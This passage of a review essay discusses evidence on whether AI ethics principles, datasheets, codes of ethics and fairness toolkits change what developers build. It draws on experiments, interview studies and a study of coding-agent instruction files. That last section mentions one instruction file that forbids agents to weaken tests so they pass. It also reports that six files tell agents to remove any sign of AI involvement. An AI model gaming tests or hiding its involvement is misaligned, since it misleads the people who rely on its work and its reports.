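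In Boyd's study, engineers with datasheets noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than engineers without them. They also relied heavily on the datasheets to work out what was wrong. This is better evidence than a questionnaire about whether people like datasheets, because Boyd observed engineers using them.

The sample was small, and eight of the 23 participants were students. None was Black and only three appeared to be women, which matters because facial recognition has made its worst errors on darker-skinned women. The datasheet template also includes questions about unfair treatment and unsuitable uses. This is by design, but it makes the result less surprising, and someone must first answer the questions honestly. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at one large technology company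 answered datasheet questions, but the study's purpose was to learn what they needed from such documents, not whether the documents changed anything.

Boyd measured what the engineers noticed, not what they went on to build.

### Do reminders and guidance change the model?

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, examined programs that about 400 engineers wrote to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university machine learning course, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

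The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- The control group received training data with a realistic flaw: the people in it were not representative. The conference abstract of *Biased Programmers?* (2020) calls this a "dataset of convenience", full of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.
- Another group received representative data.
- A third received the flawed data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
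- The last received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

The lender's repayment records have the same flaw.

Better data did the most to reduce bias. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less scattered. If someone's true score is 250, two engineers might predict 210 and 270 without a reminder, and 230 and 250 with one. The errors are smaller with the reminder, but the average prediction is still 240, ten points too low.

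Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced the bias in their programs. Most didn't understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Engineers were randomly assigned to receive the paper, but those who understood it may have been better engineers to begin with, so the paper may not explain their success.

This is much stronger evidence than a usability study because it compares randomly chosen groups and measures the finished product. It does not show how the predictions would affect job applicants, since no employer used them to hire or reject anyone. The four-page summary reports the direction of the effects but not their size, and Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of the results may be specific to their setting. Still, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about Boyd's finding. Engineers who had just read a warning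 about bias built programs that were nearly as biased as those built without one, so a datasheet that helps people notice a problem may not be enough to make them fix it. The lender might do better to spend its money on finding out how refused applicants would have repaid than on another guide for its analysts.

### What a list of tools can show

A review of published tools can help people decide what to build next by showing which problems already have tools and which don't. A problem without published tools isn't necessarily neglected, because companies may have private tools for it, or it may need a law or a committee instead. Published tools may also go unused. Berman and colleagues looked for public signs that anyone had adopted the 27 tools they reviewed, including academic citations and copies of the code, and found none for seven of them. Counting tools gives each one equal weight,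 even though one widely used tool would matter more than many unused ones.

Most publications about these tools don't show whether the tools work. Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education research, where a US government clearinghouse reviews the evidence for new curricula and teaching methods. They accept that controlled trials are difficult when both the software being tested and the teams using it keep changing. Education researchers have also had to cope with disruptions, such as pupils switching classes halfway through a trial and teachers going on strike.

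## Experiments, surveys and interviews with developers

The ACM intends its code of ethics, which Mittelstadt found short and theoretical, to be a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it serves that purpose. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

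Everyone then read 11 vignettes, short descriptions of a situation, and said what they would do in each. Seven came from dilemmas that developers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of business students. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any vignette, among either students or professionals.

In one vignette, developers could copy work data onto a personal drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 with the code of ethics and 47 of the 56 without it chose to stay late, or 84% of each group. Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. In this vignette, 21 of the 49 professionals with the code and 21 of the 56 without it were willing to write the cheating software.

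None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. That is plausible, but the students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who spotted the parallel may already have been more careful. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers couldn't check whether the same pattern held among professionals.

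The experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect of the code, because the groups were small. When opinion is evenly divided, groups of 49 and 56 must differ by about 19 percentage points for a single comparison to be statistically significant, and the researchers set a stricter threshold because they were making 11 comparisons. In one vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same option, but the difference didn't meet that threshold.

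The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compares the code with a general appeal to ethics, not with no appeal at all. Participants also only said what they would do at an imaginary company, which could not promote or dismiss them, and the decisions concerned software in general rather than AI.

A real employer can enforce its code, and enforcement may matter more than the wording. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that codes, enforcement and support from senior managers all improved ethical decisions and behaviour. This is somewhat more favourable to codes than the research Mittelstadt cited, which found effects only where organisations embedded and enforced them. However, *Good apples in good barrels*, a study of how employees respond to enforcement,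 notes that the pooled finding in favour of enforcement rests on a limited number of studies. Much of this research also concerns offences such as bribery and fraud. An instruction to be fair is harder to follow than a ban on taking bribes, because the developer still has to choose a rule for what counts as fair.

### What developers reported before and after 2022

Most other evidence comes from asking developers about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two were controlled experiments. Companies and researchers use "responsible AI" to mean work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar aims.

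The reviewers found a clear difference between earlier and later studies:

| | Studies up to 2022 | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work | Even developers without responsible AI duties call it important |
| Roles | Individual advocates usually started the work themselves | Some companies employ responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts |
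| Fairness testing | Many participants had never done any, and others improvised | More teams have an established procedure, and some look for bias before they build anything |
| Toolkits | Many participants had never used or even heard of them | Many participants use them and adapt them to their own products |

The toolkits in the last row are free software packages, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, that calculate measures of fairness.

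Some of this change may reflect whom the researchers spoke to. Once companies created specialist jobs, researchers could interview the specialists, and people whose job is fairness testing usually have a procedure for it. Surveys are hard to compare for a similar reason. Oldfield and colleagues found in 2024 that a larger share of practitioners considered fairness important than Holstein and colleagues had found in 2019, but the two teams recruited and questioned people differently.

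Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the practitioners, whatever their experience in the area, thought that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. A change in the sample can't explain this, but we can't tell from the interviews what caused the shift or whether any of the 26 built their systems differently as a result.

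Practitioners' complaints have changed much less. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, researchers reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other development work. More than 120 also found that even the people assigned to it often lacked the necessary training, and more than 100 found the available guidance too abstract. In 2024, Bughin surveyed over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that their organisations still struggled to apply published guidelines, largely because these didn't correspond to particular stages of development. Malone-Gawu interviewed nine practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), and many of them described limited enforcement of ethical standards.

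Regulation has not always solved these problems. A few studies looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. They found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the expertise to do it.

### How people misuse toolkits

Wider use of toolkits helps only if people use them properly, and researchers have repeatedly watched practitioners misuse them. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists put too much trust in charts meant to explain a model, and used them to explain away the model's suspicious behaviour. Participants in another study tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. The lender couldn't rely on deleting each applicant's group from its data either, because details such as address and job history might still reveal it.

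Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify their model with the measures they picked. The lender's accurate rule passes a test of whether good borrowers in both groups have the same chance of approval, but fails a test of equal approval rates. An analyst there could easily run both tests and publish only the result of the first.

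Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, which makes Fairlearn, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate such problems.

### Law or voluntary principles?

If practitioners do care more about AI ethics than they used to, published principles might be responsible, but so might the law. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Privacy consistently came first, while fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two surveys and lower in the other two. Privacy also has the strongest legal backing, above all from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and European practitioners often said they knew about responsible AI because of the GDPR. This fits Mittelstadt's claim that principles need legal accountability behind them.

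However, the ranking is weak evidence that the law is the cause. In one of the four surveys, Jakesch and colleagues also questioned a representative sample of Americans, who gave privacy an even higher priority than practitioners did. Most of those people don't have to make a product comply with privacy law, so they must have other reasons to care about privacy, and practitioners may share those reasons.

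Voluntary principles seem to reach practitioners too. The Australian government published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019, and Pant and colleagues found that these had shaped Australian practitioners' awareness of AI ethics. In the United States and Britain, practitioners often first realised that responsible AI mattered when their employers introduced policies on it, though such policies aren't entirely voluntary for staff.

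So principles can probably influence what developers know and talk about. It is harder to tell whether they change what developers build, because these interviews and surveys include no comparison group. Practitioners describe the law as one of their best arguments when they ask managers for money and staff. Even rules that haven't taken effect can help, because companies start preparing for them.

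Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. Only three of the 161 studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. People who volunteer for an interview about responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues, and they have reasons to present their work favourably. But many interviewees were highly critical of their employers, so a wish to look good can't explain everything they said.

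The studies also contain little about the companies that build the most capable models. Most examined AI systems that make predictions, such as the lender's, rather than systems that generate text or images. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where faster work and higher stakes may create different problems. Researchers struggle to get access even to less secretive firms.

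### What developers tell their coding agents

Researchers can also read what developers write instead of asking them what they do. Many developers now keep files of standing instructions for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software. For *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to find statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles.

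The models found at least one such statement in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. After checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that about 15% of the flagged files contained nothing relevant and that the models had missed about 11% of the files with relevant content. Accountability appeared most often, in 20.6% of files, usually as an instruction to get a person's approval before going ahead. Fairness appeared in 5.6%.

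The instructions are much more specific than most published principles. One file forbids the agent to weaken tests just to make them pass, and another requires it to translate every new label for 11 languages and regions. But the instructions mostly protect the people who make the software. Of the 702 samples the researchers read closely, 57% named developers, project maintainers or members of the project's community, while 20% named the software's users or society.

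None of the 93 fairness files the researchers read dealt with discrimination or bias. Most were about translation or making software accessible to people with disabilities. This may partly reflect the kind of software in the sample. A free program for resizing photographs has little scope for discrimination, and a lender would probably keep the code for its loan model private, so the researchers couldn't have seen it.

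These files show something developers did, which interviews can't. But Gao and colleagues classified each statement by its content, not its writer's motive. A rule against putting passwords in shared code counts as privacy protection, although any competent programmer might write it without thinking about ethics. The study also has no data from an earlier period or a comparison group, so it can't show whether published principles led anyone to write these instructions.

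The researchers also did not test whether the agents obey the instructions. Almost all the instructions are requests in ordinary language, which an agent may ignore. Settings and scripts, some of which can block an action, made up only 1.4% of the files with relevant statements. Some developers gave instructions that conflict with transparency. Of the 15 files in the close reading that dealt with crediting AI for its contributions, six contained instructions to remove any sign of AI involvement.

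### Is "gap" the right word?

Some researchers think the idea of a gap between principles and practice is itself part of the problem. In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) question the metaphor instead of proposing another way to bridge the gap. They point out that people who see a gap have produced many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks to bridge it, yet the problem persists.

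*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) develops a similar objection from interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI for fighting human trafficking. The participants are all committed to stopping exploitation, so a lack of good intentions can't easily explain why they reach different conclusions.

Participants disagreed sharply about privacy. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be victims, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot has no accounts, collects no internet addresses and includes a quick-exit button. Another participant, who investigated trafficking on the dark web, thought that protecting data above all else hindered the cause, and wanted to use as much data as possible. The two had different ideas of what responsible work required, and neither had simply failed to apply a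 principle.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points at which an ethical concern can disappear:

- People may not recognise it. When the interviewer asked one investigator whether demographic data could lead to racial profiling, he or she had almost nothing to say.
- They may decide that something else matters more. A specialist in supply-chain software said that the business had to bring in revenue first.
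- They may lack the means to act. A researcher developing a tool to detect forced labour wanted to work alongside its future users, but had a fellowship that provided neither the money nor the contacts.
- They may build something that doesn't last. Some tools lapsed after the staff who ran them left.

More ethics training might help with the first problem but would do little for the other three.

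The University of Helsinki paper *The Narrowing of Values* asks why anyone should start from principles instead of starting with a practical problem and deciding which principles are relevant to it. The paper accepts that people always narrow a value when they put it into practice. It focuses on whether the choice is reversible and whether outsiders can complain about it. By that standard, the lender's choice of fairness rule would matter less than whether refused applicants could get the lender to reconsider it.

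These critics are right that "the gap" covers several problems, but the word sometimes fits. For example, the lender's manager who released a failed model understood the rule and broke it. Fourteen interviews also can't show how often concerns disappear at each of the four points. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed no trafficking survivors, who might have raised concerns that the professionals missed.

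### Where experiments and interviews agree and clash

Experiments and interviews both suggest that telling developers about ethics is not enough. The ACM code had no detectable effect, and the warning in Cowgill's trial barely reduced bias. One explanation from the interviews is that many practitioners know about the problems but lack the training, time or authority to deal with them.

The evidence conflicts over whether written guidance influences developers. Practitioners credit company policies and government principles with making them aware of AI ethics, while McNamara and colleagues found no sign that a code changed anyone's decisions. Both findings could be correct. Guidance may help people notice a problem, as Boyd's datasheets did, without changing what they do about it. McNamara's participants saw the code once, in a questionnaire, while employees may work under a policy for years,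 with colleagues who refer to it and managers who enforce it. However, people often misjudge what influenced them, so the practitioners may be wrong to credit the guidance.

Interviews and experiments also support different remedies. In interviews, practitioners often ask for training and for tools that suit their own products, while the results of Cowgill's trial support using better data. Developers are unlikely to learn the value of better data from experience, because they rarely see how the same model would have performed with it.
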